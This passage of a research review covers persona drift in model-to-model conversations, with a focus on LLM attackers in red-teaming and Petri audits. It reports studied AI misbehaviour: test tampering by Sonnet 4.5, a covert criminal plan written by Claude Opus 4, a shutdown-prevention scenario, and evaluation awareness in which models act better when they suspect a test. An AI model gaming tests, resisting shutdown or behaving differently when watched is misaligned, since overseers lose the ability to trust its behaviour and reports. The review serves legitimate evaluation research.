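The obvious remedy for that second kind of forgetting is a reminder. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) tested when to give one and what to put in it. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 35B each played a student with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) who tells a friend about the school day. The student's symptoms were either moderate or strong. There were 1,200 conversations, each with 14 messages from each side, which the paper counts as 28 turns.

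After every four messages, the same four models rated the student on 18 symptoms from a clinical questionnaire, giving a score from 0 to 54. Without reminders, the average score fell from 27.5 at the first rating to 7.6 at the last.

The reminders came in three forms. The first repeated the full description of the student, and the second was two sentences telling the model to remember its persona. The third was a short instruction from a separate monitor model, which compared the latest ratings with the first ones and wrote about whichever symptoms had faded or become too strong. Some conversations had reminders on a fixed schedule, and others had them only when the score had moved by more than about four points. The student model saw each reminder for only one reply, and the friend never saw any of them.

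| Reminder | Timing | Typical number of reminders | Score at first and last rating | Reduction in rate of decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 | 27.5 → 7.6 | – |
| Two sentences | Fixed | 3 | 26.9 → 10.9 | 22% |
| Two sentences | When score moved | 5 | 26.6 → 10.6 | 27% |
| Full description | Fixed | 3 | 26.3 → 13.2 | 35% |
| Full description | When score moved | 4 | 26.2 → 12.9 | 38% |
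| Specific instruction | When score moved | 3 | 26.6 → 18.9 | 87% |

The last column covers only the period after the second rating, when reminders could first have an effect. Much of the loss had already happened by then, so even the best method ended well below where it started.

Waiting for signs of drift before sending a reminder had no clear advantage over a fixed schedule. It used no fewer reminders and required constant ratings. The full description worked somewhat better as a reminder than the two sentences, but both wore off quickly. The score rose by 0.8 points on average between two ratings with a full reminder in between, and fell by 5.2 between two ratings without one, although the 5.2 includes the steep early drop.

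The specific instructions were far more effective, but their 87% probably overstates the benefit, because the monitor told the student which questionnaire items to express more strongly and the judges then scored the student on the same items. The method also needs the most computation, since four judges fill in the questionnaire every four messages and another model writes the instructions. Leins and colleagues didn't measure how much computation it used in total.

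Some of the decline in the score may reflect ordinary conversation rather than a lapse in the role, because the judges saw only the latest four messages. A student who has already described losing the homework and daydreaming in class has no reason to describe these things again. No human raters checked the scores.

In red teaming, a practical way to apply these results is to repeat the attacker's full objective every few turns, which takes little compute and needs no monitor. A monitor could give more specific reminders, for example that the attacker hasn't asked for a brand since turn 6. But none of these studies tested reminders on an attacker. The student with ADHD made no requests that conflict with a model's safety training, and the friend was a sympathetic listener, so the results may not carry over to red teaming.

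### Training a model to be a user

A developer can train a model for the user's role from the start instead of correcting an assistant. Naous and colleagues took two Llama models that had learned to predict text but had no training as assistants, and trained them on the users' side of about 344,000 real conversations with ChatGPT. These models and a similar earlier one avoided answering their own question 91% to 98% of the time and stuck to their original subject 94% to 98% of the time. Training the larger new model took 227 hours on four graphics processors, but a developer has to do this only once.

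*Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) argues more broadly that much of the work on fixing simulated users would be unnecessary if researchers didn't start from assistant models.

A model that simulates ordinary users isn't an attacker, because ordinary users seldom spend 30 turns trying to get around a rule. Training on attack messages isn't enough either, since Owiredu-Ashley's attacker, which was trained only on single messages, still drifted in long conversations. Nobody has yet trained an attacker on long, persistent conversations and checked whether it keeps its role.

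### Staying in role can become a caricature

A model can stay in role without being a convincing user. Leins and colleagues point out that a reminder can preserve a stereotype as easily as an accurate portrayal, and they didn't measure how natural the conversations were.

Jeong and colleagues' work gives some reason to worry. They strengthened the user role by adding their vector to Qwen's activations while it played a student struggling with maths. Real students expressed doubt in 33.7% of their messages and made mistakes in 9.7%. The unaltered model was already slightly above both figures, at 39.4% and 12.7%, and the strongest adjustment raised them to 57.2% and 24.7%.

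The model's writing became slightly more like that of real students in general. But when the prompt also described a particular student's writing style, the strongest adjustment lowered the overall similarity to that student from 3.49 to 3.20 on a five-point scale.

This evidence is indirect, because adding numbers inside a network isn't the same as adding a reminder to a prompt. Still, reminders could make an attacker overplay its role. Petri's scenario of a user near the start of a manic episode is a useful test because the signs are subtle at first. If regular reminders make the attacker display every symptom in every message, it will stay in role for all 30 turns, but the target will recognise the problem much more easily than it would with a real person.

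## Theories of why conversations between models drift

Researchers proposed early on that models drift because their original instructions lose influence. This is presumably what happens if reminders keep a model in its role for longer, but it doesn't explain everything the experiments found. According to other theories, a model gradually loses the personality its training gave it, copies what is already in the transcript, or adds a small bias to every message until the bias dominates the conversation. More than one of these theories may be true, but their predictions differ.

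### Fading attention to the instructions

In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) had two copies of Llama 2 70B talk to each other for eight rounds, each writing one message per round. Each copy had its own system prompt, such as "Always reply in French" or an instruction to be joyful. To test the second copy in a round, the researchers replaced the first copy's message with a set question and scored the answer with a short program, such as one that detects French. Across 200 conversations, the second copy gradually stopped following its own prompt and began to follow its partner's. GPT-3.5 Turbo followed its instructions more consistently, with a drop of about 10%.

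Li and colleagues suspected that attention was responsible. When a model writes a word, each of its attention heads (the parts that draw on earlier text) divides a total weight of 1 among all the words so far. The system prompt's share at word t is

π(t) = Σ αₜ,ᵢ, summed over the words i of the system prompt

In one attention head of the smaller Llama 2 7B, the prompt's share of attention stayed almost level while the model wrote a message and dropped sharply after each message from its partner. If the head had divided its weight evenly, the share would have fallen steadily with every word added. The partner's text therefore seemed to reduce the prompt's share more than length alone would. Li and colleagues suggest that a model's own words stay close to the prompt in its internal representation, while a partner's words can introduce something new.

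The researchers acknowledge that this shows only that drift and fading attention occur together. They also tried raising the prompt's share of attention from π to πᵏ, with k between 0 and 1. With k = 0.5, a share of 4% becomes 20%. The model followed its prompt better but did worse on a test of general knowledge. Extra attention can evidently strengthen an instruction, but it might do so even if fading attention didn't cause the drift.

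Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, measured the prompt's influence more directly. Xiang gave a model two different prompts followed by exactly the same human-written text, so any remaining difference in the model's internal state had to come from the prompts. After t tokens of shared text, the difference had shrunk roughly in proportion to

t^(−α)

with α between about 0.55 and 0.7 in trained models. If α is 0.6, ten times as much text leaves a quarter of the difference. Attention weights were a poor guide to this influence, because heads can put a lot of weight on a word without taking much information from it.

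In a real conversation, an attacker's own messages also reinforce its objective. While the attacker keeps asking for a brand of frying pan, the transcript repeats the objective in its prompt. After several turns on rye bread, it loses that reinforcement too.

Fading attention is probably not the whole explanation, because if it were, shortening the transcript should undo the drift. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 models in long coding sessions and found that condensing the transcript did not reliably undo it, although restating the instructions helped.

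*DIAL* (2026) provides different evidence against a purely attention-based account. Its method pushes every word a model writes towards a chosen concept, so the effect doesn't depend on attention to an earlier instruction. The effect still weakened in conversation. Over turns 2 to 10, the model scored 0.65 points lower than on the same requests asked separately. By the tenth turn its score was 0.75, while a version trained with earlier turns in view never fell below 1.33. Some drift may therefore come from training models mostly on short exchanges.

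### Movement along the Assistant Axis

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for drift in the numbers inside the network. They had three open models answer 240 questions, both as the ordinary assistant and as each of 275 characters, such as a consultant, a pirate or a ghost. The difference between the averages gives a direction:

axis = average of h_assistant − average of h_character

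Here h is the model's internal state as it writes. The further h lies along this direction, the more the model resembles its default assistant.

Other models then played the user in conversations of up to 15 turns. The three models stayed close to the assistant end when helping with code or writing, but moved away from it when the user described emotional problems or questioned them about their nature. When the researchers artificially pushed models far from the assistant end, the models often wrote in a mystical or theatrical style, much like Claude's bliss conversations.

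The latest user message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. Lu and colleagues conclude that a model's position depends mostly on what the user has just written, not on where the model was before. If so, one plain technical question should bring a drifting model most of the way back, however long the transcript, a recovery that the fading attention theory does not predict.

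A model's position on the axis also seems to affect its behaviour. When Lu and colleagues stopped the models' internal states from moving too far from the assistant end, harmful answers to prompts that assigned the model a dangerous character fell by nearly 60%, with no loss on tests of ability. But the axis mainly describes a model's position and doesn't explain why a particular message changes it.

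In red teaming, the target and the attacker may drift in opposite directions. The target starts as an assistant and can move away from that role, while the attacker starts as a user and probably moves towards the assistant role when it loses its own. Bullwinkel and colleagues' attackers seemed to do this when they answered the harmful request themselves. Ko and Geiping discuss a similar idea, that without a human partner a model settles into whatever character its training reinforced most. Lu and colleagues measured only the models playing the assistant, so testing whether the two drift in opposite directions would require measuring the attacker too.

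### Repetition that makes more repetition likely

A language model predicts the next words from the words so far, and a phrase that has already appeared several times is more likely to appear again. *Learning to Break the Loop* (2022) calls this self-reinforcement. In an example from *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023), repeating the sentence "Answer is A" in a model's input raised the probability that the model would write "A" after "Answer is" from 0.03 to almost 1.

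Because the transcript keeps growing, a current model never receives exactly the same input twice. But the transcript also contains every earlier repetition, and these make further repetition more likely.

Pipis, Garg and colleagues (*Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, 2025) reproduced the effect in a small model trained to find routes through a network of points. When one in a thousand training examples was an endless loop, the model became more likely to repeat a loop the longer it had been looping. Without those examples, the probability stayed roughly constant.

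A simple calculation shows why so few examples can matter. Suppose ordinary text repeats its last move 30% of the time, and one text in a thousand does nothing but repeat. After five repetitions in a row, there is a 29% chance that the text is one of the repetitive ones, and after ten the chance is over 99%.

Something still has to start the loop. Pipis and colleagues suggest that a model may fall back on an easy move when it can't identify the right one. Suppose the training examples make the easy move with probability p and the right one otherwise, but the model can't tell the right move from n − 1 others. It will learn to give each of the n moves a probability of

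(1 − p) / n

If the easy move has probability p = 0.3 and n = 5 alternatives share the rest equally, each alternative has probability 0.14. A model that always takes its most probable option will then make the easy move every time, even though it appears in only 30% of the examples. For an attacker, the easy move might be to ask for a brand again, while a promising new approach is hard to find.

This theory predicts more loops against targets that are harder to attack. The evidence so far comes from mathematics, where one small model that Pipis and colleagues tested looped on 51% of its attempts at hard problems and 13% of those at easy ones. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random, reduced looping. But it didn't make the model better at identifying the right step, so the model still took longer than necessary.

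Kim, Godiva and colleagues (2026), in *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations*, separated repetition from forgetting. They studied two speech models that discard the oldest part of a conversation when their memory is full. Both models eventually fell into repetition, silence and gibberish. Increasing the memory size delayed silence and gibberish roughly in proportion, but repetition showed no clear relation to memory size. Exempting just the first entry in memory from being discarded prevented gibberish in every run. The more times the researchers inserted the word "purple" into a model's output, the more often the model then repeated it. Researchers could run a similar test on text models by varying the transcript length and the number of repetitions separately.

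Imitation also helps explain why Li and colleagues' models adopted their partners' instructions. A model that had only stopped following its own prompt would probably return to its default behaviour rather than start writing in French because its partner did.

### Small biases that build up

Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* compares the bliss conversations to an experiment in which people had ChatGPT copy the same picture over and over. Small changes in one direction accumulated until everyone in the picture was a caricature. Claude may likewise have a slight leaning towards warm, spiritual talk. It would be too weak to notice in an answer about flatworm genetics, but two copies of Claude talking to each other could build on it with each message.

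How far this goes depends on how much of each message's tone the next one keeps. If xₙ is the warmth of message n, each reply keeps a fraction r of it, and the model adds a bias b, then

xₙ₊₁ = r xₙ + b

and the warmth settles at b / (1 − r). With r = 0.5 it settles at twice the bias, and with r = 0.95 at twenty times the bias. If the partner has an equal bias in the opposite direction, the second case settles at about half of b for one model and minus half of b for the other. Amplification therefore requires a bias that both models share, and a pair with opposite leanings should show much less of it.

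Sam Bowman and Kyle Fish, who ran such experiments at Anthropic, broadly accepted this theory in *Claude Finds God*, where Bowman said it "feels about right". But their interviewer pointed out that if each copy exaggerates the other's mood, the conversation should become more and more manic, whereas it actually calms down and ends in near silence. Fish agreed that the conversations pass through distinct phases, and was also surprised that the same tendency so consistently prevailed over all the others.

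Something other than warmth may be building up. The forum post *'Spiritual bliss' attractor state* suggests several candidates, including simplicity and how hard a statement is to contradict. "Everything is one" is simple and hard to dispute, and silence is even simpler. These candidates would fit the calm ending, but it is easy to find a quantity that fits after seeing where a conversation went. A better test would choose the quantity in advance and check whether it rises at every stage.

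The same post considers whether conversations drift towards bliss because the models prefer it. One commenter cited Claude's positive description of the transcripts as evidence. The reply was that a model can describe a state as joyful without having steered the conversation towards it. In an Anthropic experiment, copies of Claude that could end the conversation usually did so before the bliss stage, which also counts against a strong preference.

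Bowman also said that the models would discuss an assigned subject until they reached a natural stopping point, and only then turn to gratitude and bliss. The equivalent in a red-teaming run would be the point where the attacker runs out of attacks to try. If so, drift should begin earlier for attackers with fewer attacks to try, rather than after a fixed number of turns.

### Cycles under repeated paraphrase

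Some models alternate between two wordings even when they can't see that they are repeating themselves. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, had eight models paraphrase a sentence, then paraphrase the result, and so on for 15 rounds. The models soon began to switch between two versions. In one example, GPT-4o mini called the filibuster "a safeguard", then "a protection", then "a safeguard" again.

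To measure this, the researchers compared each version Tᵢ with the one two rounds earlier:

τ = 1 − average of d(Tᵢ, Tᵢ₋₂)

Here d is the share of the text you would have to edit to turn one version into the other, so a perfect two-step cycle scores 1. Llama 3 70B scored 0.60 and Qwen2.5 7B scored 0.86, while an ordinary paraphrase compared with its source would score about 0.32.

The cycle persisted when the researchers switched between four models, and when they chose one of four prompts at random each round. The models therefore seem to share some preferences about wording. Replacing 5% of the words with synonyms made little difference, while swapping words around weakened the cycle more.

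Each model saw only the latest version, so it couldn't have been copying a pattern in a transcript. Wang and colleagues attribute the cycle to the symmetry of paraphrasing. If B is a good paraphrase of A, then A is a good paraphrase of B. They found similar cycles in other reversible tasks, such as translating a text and then translating it back. Their method also encouraged cycles, because each round kept the most probable of ten candidates. Choosing one at random weakened the cycling.

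Most replies aren't reversible in this way. For example, instructions for seasoning cast iron don't lead back to the question that prompted them. The theory fits best when an attacker keeps rewording the same request and the target keeps rewording the same refusal.

Showing the models more history may not prevent cycles. When Wang and colleagues showed them the previous version as well as the current one and required the new version to differ from both, the cycle lengthened from two steps to three. A tester should therefore compare each message with several earlier ones, since comparing it only with the previous message would miss both kinds of cycle.

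### A chain of Bayesian learners

*Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (Griffiths and Kalish, 2007) offers a more general account of where such a process ends up. It analyses a chain in which each person learns a language from the previous learner and then produces examples for the next. Seeded iterated learning, the training method that limited language drift, draws on the same line of research.

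Each learner starts with a prior, P(h), the probability it gives to each possible language h before hearing anything. After hearing some data d, it updates this to a posterior by Bayes' rule:

P(h | d) = P(d | h) P(h) / P(d)

It then samples a language from these updated probabilities. Griffiths and Kalish proved that if all the learners share a prior, and any language can eventually be replaced by another, the probability that a learner speaks a given language converges to that language's prior probability, whichever language the first speaker used.

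The first step of the proof is to show that the prior reproduces itself. If one learner's language follows the prior, the probability that the next learner picks language i is

Σ_d P(i | d) Σ_j P(d | j) P(j) = Σ_d P(i | d) P(d) = P(i)

The rest follows from the standard result that chains of this kind approach the only distribution that stays the same from one step to the next. Informally, the first speaker's influence weakens each time someone passes the language on, while the prior affects every learner.

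To apply this to a conversation, suppose that each speaker is either cooperative or adversarial. The prior is 0.8 for cooperative and 0.2 for adversarial, and each message gives the right impression of its writer 70% of the time. A reader who sees a friendly message concludes that the conversation is cooperative with probability

0.7 × 0.8 / (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2) = 0.90

After a hostile message, the figure is still 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.14) = 0.63. The reader then becomes cooperative or adversarial with these probabilities and writes the next message. An adversarial writer sends a friendly message 30% of the time and a hostile one 70% of the time, so the next speaker is cooperative with probability

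0.3 × 0.90 + 0.7 × 0.63 = 0.71

The same calculation gives 0.82 for a cooperative writer. After two steps, a chain that started adversarial is cooperative with probability 0.71 × 0.82 + 0.29 × 0.71 = 0.79.

| Steps | Probability of cooperative, adversarial start | Probability of cooperative, cooperative start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

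After two messages, a hostile start has almost no remaining effect, although nobody intended this. But the chain returns to the prior without going beyond it, so the theorem would explain why nearly all of Claude Opus 4's free conversations turned to consciousness only if the model's prior for that subject was already very high.

Learners who always pick the most probable option can exaggerate a bias. In this example, cooperation remains the more likely reading even after a hostile message, so every speaker after the first would be cooperative and the 80% leaning would become 100%. A model at a very low temperature is roughly comparable to such a learner, so if the analogy holds, lowering the temperature should make a model's usual endings more common.

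### How a conversation differs from the chain

A learner in the chain sees only the previous learner's output, but a language model sees the whole transcript. More evidence slows the return to the prior. If each learner in the example saw five independent messages from the previous one instead of one, a chain with an adversarial start would be cooperative with probability 0.44 after one step and 0.64 after two. The probability would still settle at 0.80. The opening messages stay in a transcript, however, so their influence may never disappear. In Ko and Geiping's debates, replies on different topics became more varied over time for five of the eight models, which would be unexpected if the starting point simply lost its influence.

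The system prompt also stays in the conversation, where it acts as evidence that the model rereads at every turn. Suppose the attacker's prompt tells it to be adversarial and the attacker treats this as 90% reliable. Its prior odds of 4 to 1 in favour of cooperation become 4 to 9, which is a 0.31 probability of cooperation. A chain of such attackers would settle at 0.31 instead of 0.80. If the prompt gradually loses influence, as Li and colleagues propose, the probability rises back towards 0.80. Fading attention and a return to the prior could therefore be two parts of one explanation.

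Finally, the theorem requires every learner to have the same prior, which an attacker and a target usually don't. If the attacker with a prior of 0.31 alternates with a target whose prior is 0.80, and each reads only the other's latest message, the attacker ends up cooperative on 37% of its turns and the target on 75%. The gap between them shrinks by 22% but doesn't close. That is near the average contraction of 23.6% in Ko and Geiping's debates, but the match is a coincidence, because the 22% would change with a different figure for the reliability of the messages.

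According to this theory, the attacker stops pursuing its objective only if its prompt loses influence. Repeating the full objective at every turn should therefore keep it mostly adversarial. If the attacker still became just as friendly, the drift would need another explanation, such as imitation of the target or a bias that the two models share.

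## Observations from red-teaming runs and safety audits

Models with an assigned objective also drift, but researchers who run red-teaming conversations seldom report how often, because they set out to measure what the target does. Most of the evidence about attackers comes from footnotes, remarks about trial runs and a few printed transcripts. Recent studies of Petri audits do measure whether the auditor keeps to its assignment, although they focus mainly on whether the target can tell that it is being tested.

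### Offensive replies over eight turns

In the multi-turn tests that Perez and colleagues ran in 2022, DeepMind's Gopher was both the attacker and the target, with a different prompt for each role. The attacker's prompt described a user trying to provoke the chatbot into rude or threatening replies. Some versions opened with a question from the earlier single-question tests. In others, the prompt included two example conversations in which people had drawn many offensive replies. The researchers also ran conversations with a non-hostile user for comparison.

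Gopher had been trained to continue text, with no training as a helpful assistant. Its replies to the hostile user tended to grow more offensive over the eight turns, whereas many later chatbots grow warmer when they talk to themselves. This contrast fits the theory that models imitate what is already in the transcript, because imitation can amplify either hostility or friendliness.

Perez and colleagues concluded that offensive replies lead to more offensive replies, because the chance of another rose with each consecutive one. But the same pattern could appear even if the replies had no effect on each other. Suppose that in half of the conversations every reply has a 50% chance of being offensive, perhaps because of the subject, and in the other half the chance is 10%. The overall rate is 30%. After one offensive reply, the conversation is probably from the riskier half, so the chance that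 the next reply is offensive rises to 43%. After two in a row, it is 48%.

Early endings may explain part of the rise in offensive replies from turn to turn. The attacker ended 25% of conversations early by writing two line breaks in a row. If 20 of 100 conversations are offensive at every turn and 25 harmless ones stop early, the offensive share of the rest is 27% instead of 20%, even though no reply has changed. Perez and colleagues don't report which conversations ended early, and they didn't count how many of the attacker's later messages were still provocations.

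### An attacker that thanked its target

Owiredu-Ashley's ADVERSA study of March 2026 contains the clearest description of an attacker giving up its objective. Ordinary models made poor attackers. In preliminary experiments, GPT-4 refused about 85% of requests to write a test message, so Owiredu-Ashley trained a version of Llama 3.1 70B on examples of such messages to make it rarely refuse.

The trial runs in which this attacker ended up thanking its target had a 30-turn limit. The drift began after about turn 15, and nothing in the attacker's messages from turns 20 to 30 served its objective.

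However, the paper doesn't give a rate of drift. It omits how many trial conversations there were, how many drifted, which targets took part and how Owiredu-Ashley decided where the drift began. The trials show that an attacker can drift, but the figure of 15 turns is only an impression.

Owiredu-Ashley attributes the drift to training on single messages. A target tends to write articulate, helpful text even when refusing, and this text makes up a growing part of what the attacker reads. An attacker that has learned only from short, hostile examples may start to imitate it. The drift would look much the same if the attacker were returning to the assistant role, since it started out as an assistant model. The trial runs can't distinguish the two explanations.

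Before the main experiment, Owiredu-Ashley cut the limit from 30 turns to 10 and added an instruction to the attacker's prompt. The instruction warned the attacker that its turns were limited and told it never to acknowledge, compliment or copy the target's tone. Because the new limit was below the point where drift had appeared, the experiment can't show whether the instruction works. Testing that would require 30-turn conversations with and without it.

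### Three lost turns against one target

In the main experiment, the attacker still refused three times to write a test message, so the target received nothing on those turns. Owiredu-Ashley writes that the changes reduced the attacker's failures without eliminating them. But refusal and drift are different failures, and the paper gives no count of refusals in the trial runs for comparison.

All three refusals came in conversations with Gemini 3.1 Pro, two of them in the same conversation. According to the paper, they cost 3 of Gemini's 10 possible attack turns. That can't be right, because Gemini took part in five conversations with an average of 8.2 turns each, or 41 turns in total:

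| Target | Conversations | Average turns | Total turns | Attacker refusals | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 | 6.4 | 32 | 0 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5 | 8.2 | 41 | 3 | 1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5 | 8.4 | 42 | 0 | 1 |
| All | 15 | 7.67 | 115 | 3 | 4 |

The attacker therefore lost about 7% of its turns against Gemini, not 30%. Gemini received 38 attacks and Claude only 32, because two of Claude's conversations ended with a success on the first turn. The paper's caveat that Gemini faced fewer attacks than the other targets is therefore wrong.

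Owiredu-Ashley suggests that the wording of Gemini's refusals may have triggered what remained of the attacker's safety training. If so, a target that refuses in a certain style could stop the attack and look safer as a result. Three attacker refusals are too few to establish this. If they were distributed at random across the 115 turns, all three would involve the same target about 12% of the time.

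The success rates are equally uncertain. Each objective was tried once against each target, so the gap between Claude's 40% and Gemini's 20% comes from a single conversation. Four successes in 15 conversations are compatible with a true rate from about 11% to 52%. Owiredu-Ashley had planned 6,000 conversations but couldn't afford them.

The paper doesn't report how many of the 112 messages that reached a target were on-task. Outsiders can't easily count them either, because Owiredu-Ashley released the logs without the attack prompts. Withholding the prompts is a reasonable precaution, but labeling each turn as on-task or off-task would have revealed nothing dangerous.

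### Bliss after harmful compliance

The target can drift as well. According to Anthropic's system card, Claude Opus 4 entered the "spiritual bliss" state within 50 turns about 13% of the time in automated audits that gave it a specific task or role, sometimes a harmful one.

The system card includes a representative example of such an audit, in which the auditor tried to draw out dangerous reward-seeking behaviour. Early on, Claude Opus 4 complied and wrote a detailed plan for a covert network that looked criminal. By the middle of the conversation, it was reflecting on how understanding the system had fulfilled the system's purpose. It ended with the Japanese words for "one" and "emptiness" and a few lines in the style of a Buddhist text.

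The misbehaviour in this audit came before the drift, so a judge that reads the whole transcript can still find it, while one that scores only the final reply would see a harmless poem. If the drift had come first, the audit might have ended before reaching the plan. One example isn't enough to tell which order is more common.

The 13% is a share of conversations, not of turns. If every affected audit lasted 50 turns and drifted at turn 25, the drift would take up about 6.5% of all turns. Anthropic doesn't say at which turn the state typically began. The printed example contains only the target's messages, so it doesn't show whether the auditor kept pressing until the end or joined in.

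Letting the target leave is one way to avoid empty turns. In another experiment in the system card, an auditor based on Claude played 850 simulated users, and Claude Opus 4 could end the conversation at any time. It was most likely to leave before turn 7 when users asked for harmful or sexual content or invaded someone's privacy, and it seldom left conversations about coding or legal advice. An exit option would therefore cut short many of the conversations that red-teaming is meant to study.

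Repetitive loops may also affect the target. Anthropic screened 250,000 conversations between real users and an early version of the model and found apparent distress in 0.55% of them. This happened most often when users repeated requests for harmful content, and ordinary refusals seemed to escalate into expressions of distress. A target may therefore behave differently at turn 25 of a loop than at turn 5, even if the attacker's message hasn't changed.

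### Fixed and adaptive pressure on mental health chatbots

An attacker that follows a schedule has fewer opportunities to drift, because the target's replies don't determine its next step. *The Slow Drift of Support*, from January 2026, compares this kind of attacker with one that adapts, using 50 simulated patients, each with a background and a psychological weakness. Each patient followed a 20-turn plan in the fixed mode, while a planner chose each step in the adaptive mode.

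The targets were three general-purpose chatbots. A conversation ended at turn 20 or as soon as the target crossed a boundary, for example by promising that everything would be fine, acting as a therapist or agreeing with a harmful belief. The paper mentions 150 tests in total, but its percentages are only consistent with 150 tests in each mode.

| Target | Crossed a boundary, fixed | Crossed a boundary, adaptive | Average turn, fixed | Average turn, adaptive |
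|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 98% | 88% | 9.14 | 3.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86% | 88% | 9.77 | 6.25 |
| Grok 3 | 78% | 88% | 8.69 | 4.02 |
| All | 87.3% | 88% | 9.21 | 4.64 |

Adaptive patients needed about half as many turns to succeed but succeeded no more often overall. Someone who can run 20 turns might therefore do as well with a schedule, while someone limited to five would probably find much more with an adaptive attacker.

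The researchers interpret the later failures in the fixed mode as a gradual erosion of the target's boundaries, but the schedule itself could explain much of the delay. In the one plan they excerpt, the patient spends the first six turns talking about busy shifts at a café, tips and problems with a roommate, so the target isn't yet under pressure during those turns. The researchers could have separated the two explanations by sending the later messages without the earlier ones.

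Those six turns also make it harder to define an on-task turn. A patient attacker that talks about the café to build trust is pursuing its objective, but one that talks about rye bread because it has forgotten the cookware is not. Someone who read only turn 4 of each conversation couldn't tell them apart. A judge has to know the attacker's plan or see whether the attacker eventually returns to the target topic.

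Adaptive pressure often produced a single kind of failure for a given type of patient, while the fixed schedule produced more varied failures. With patients who had delusions or paranoia, for example, every failure recorded under adaptive pressure was agreement with a harmful belief. This narrowing resembles that of trained attackers, although no weights were updated. The planner may simply have kept exploiting the first weakness it found. But across all patients, the most common failure, excessive reassurance, made up a smaller share in the adaptive mode (48.5%) than in the fixed mode (56.5%). The narrowing happened within patient types, and some of those groups must have been small.

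GPT-5.2 wrote the patients' profiles, played the patients, planned the adaptive attacks and judged the replies, so a blind spot in that model could affect every stage of the test. The researchers checked logs from 20 patients by hand to confirm that the recorded failures met the criteria, but they don't report whether any patient fell out of character. The design left little time for patients to do so, since only 19 conversations in the fixed mode and 18 in the adaptive mode finished without a failure.

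### Unrealistic conversations and degenerate ones

A test can also fail because the target recognises it as a test. Many capable models have this ability, called evaluation awareness, and they may behave better when they suspect they are being tested. Most recent work on improving Petri has tried to reduce evaluation awareness by making audits more realistic.

An unrealistic conversation isn't necessarily degenerate. In the cooking example, where the attacker is trying to get the assistant to name a brand of cookware, all four combinations are possible:

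| | Attacker still pursuing its objective | Attacker no longer pursuing it |
|---|---|---|
| Could pass for real use | Asks about a pan, gets sidetracked by dinner, then asks for a brand again | Chats about how to store rye bread |
| Looks like a test | Asks for a brand in ten tidy steps, each slightly more insistent | Trades thanks and smiling faces with the assistant |

The tidy ten-step conversation tests the assistant, but the result may apply only when the assistant suspects a test. The chat about rye bread tests nothing, though it could easily come from a real user. Because the chat would score higher on realism, a realism score can't replace a check on whether the attacker is on-task.

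Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added a realism check in which a separate model reviews each auditor message before it is sent and triggers a rewrite if it seems implausible. Anthropic also revised the scenarios by hand, adding concrete names and places and making the opportunities to misbehave less obvious. On Claude models, the check reduced signs of evaluation awareness by a median of 37.2%, the new scenarios by 21.7%, and both together by 47.3%. These figures cover only cases where the target openly mentioned a test.

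The check has to leave some implausible details in place. For example, a scenario that tests what a model does with unusual authority has to give it that authority. Anthropic therefore distinguishes clues that come from the task from clues that come from a badly simulated environment, such as inconsistent tool results, and tries to remove only the latter. It acknowledges that the boundary isn't always clear.

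Greater realism also created a new way for an audit to test nothing. When Anthropic placed opportunities to misbehave later in the conversation and surrounded them with ordinary material, some targets missed them. Under these conditions, several models took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative. A low score may therefore mean only that the target never noticed the opportunity, even if the auditor followed its instructions throughout.

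### Audits with real system prompts and code

To compare audits with real use, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, used a measure called the realism win rate. A judge model reads one audit transcript and one transcript of real use, and decides which looks more realistic. The win rate is the share of such pairs in which it picks the audit:

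realism win rate = pairs in which the judge picks the audit ÷ all pairs

If the judge couldn't tell the two apart, the win rate would be about 50%.

The researchers ran 50 audits of Claude Sonnet 4.5, each with up to 60 turns. In each audit, the user asked the target to fix a bug and make the code pass a test without changing the test, which no correct fix could pass. The win rate averaged 4.6% with an ordinary Petri auditor, which has to invent the system prompt, tools and code. It rose to 32.8% when the auditor could draw on a library of real system prompts, tool definitions and code.

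The target, Sonnet 4.5, tampered with the tests about as often in the more realistic audits as in the others. This could mean that it doesn't adjust its behaviour when it suspects a test, or that a win rate of 32.8% is still too low to remove the suspicion. Kissane and colleagues point out that a model might behave differently only when it is almost certain that a situation is real.

Real materials helped much less when the scenario itself was suspicious. In one audit, the target received alerts that a newer model was about to replace it, and it could prevent the shutdown. Adding real materials left the win rate near zero. A more detailed and plausible version of the scenario raised it to 15.0%, and adding real materials to that version raised it to 19.3%. The judge also flagged harmful conversations with real users as possible tests, so its judgments depend partly on whether a conversation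 is harmful.

Kissane and colleagues also noticed that the auditor often carried on as normal after the target clearly indicated that it suspected a test. Such a conversation could pass every check for drift and repetition and still be poor evidence of how the target behaves in real use. The researchers tried instructing the auditor to watch for remarks that showed suspicion, return to an earlier point and rewrite its message. The final version of each conversation contained fewer of these remarks, but the researchers later abandoned the method.

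Another approach is to run the target inside the software that people actually use. Dish, an add-on that Anthropic announced with the third version of Petri, does this. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) tested it with coding tools such as Claude Code. The win rate rose from 9% to 21% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 0.1% to 3% for GPT-5.5. The gains for three other models were too small to be statistically reliable. These figures aren't comparable with the 32.8% because the scenarios, judges and real transcripts differed.

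### Realistic messages in an unrealistic conversation

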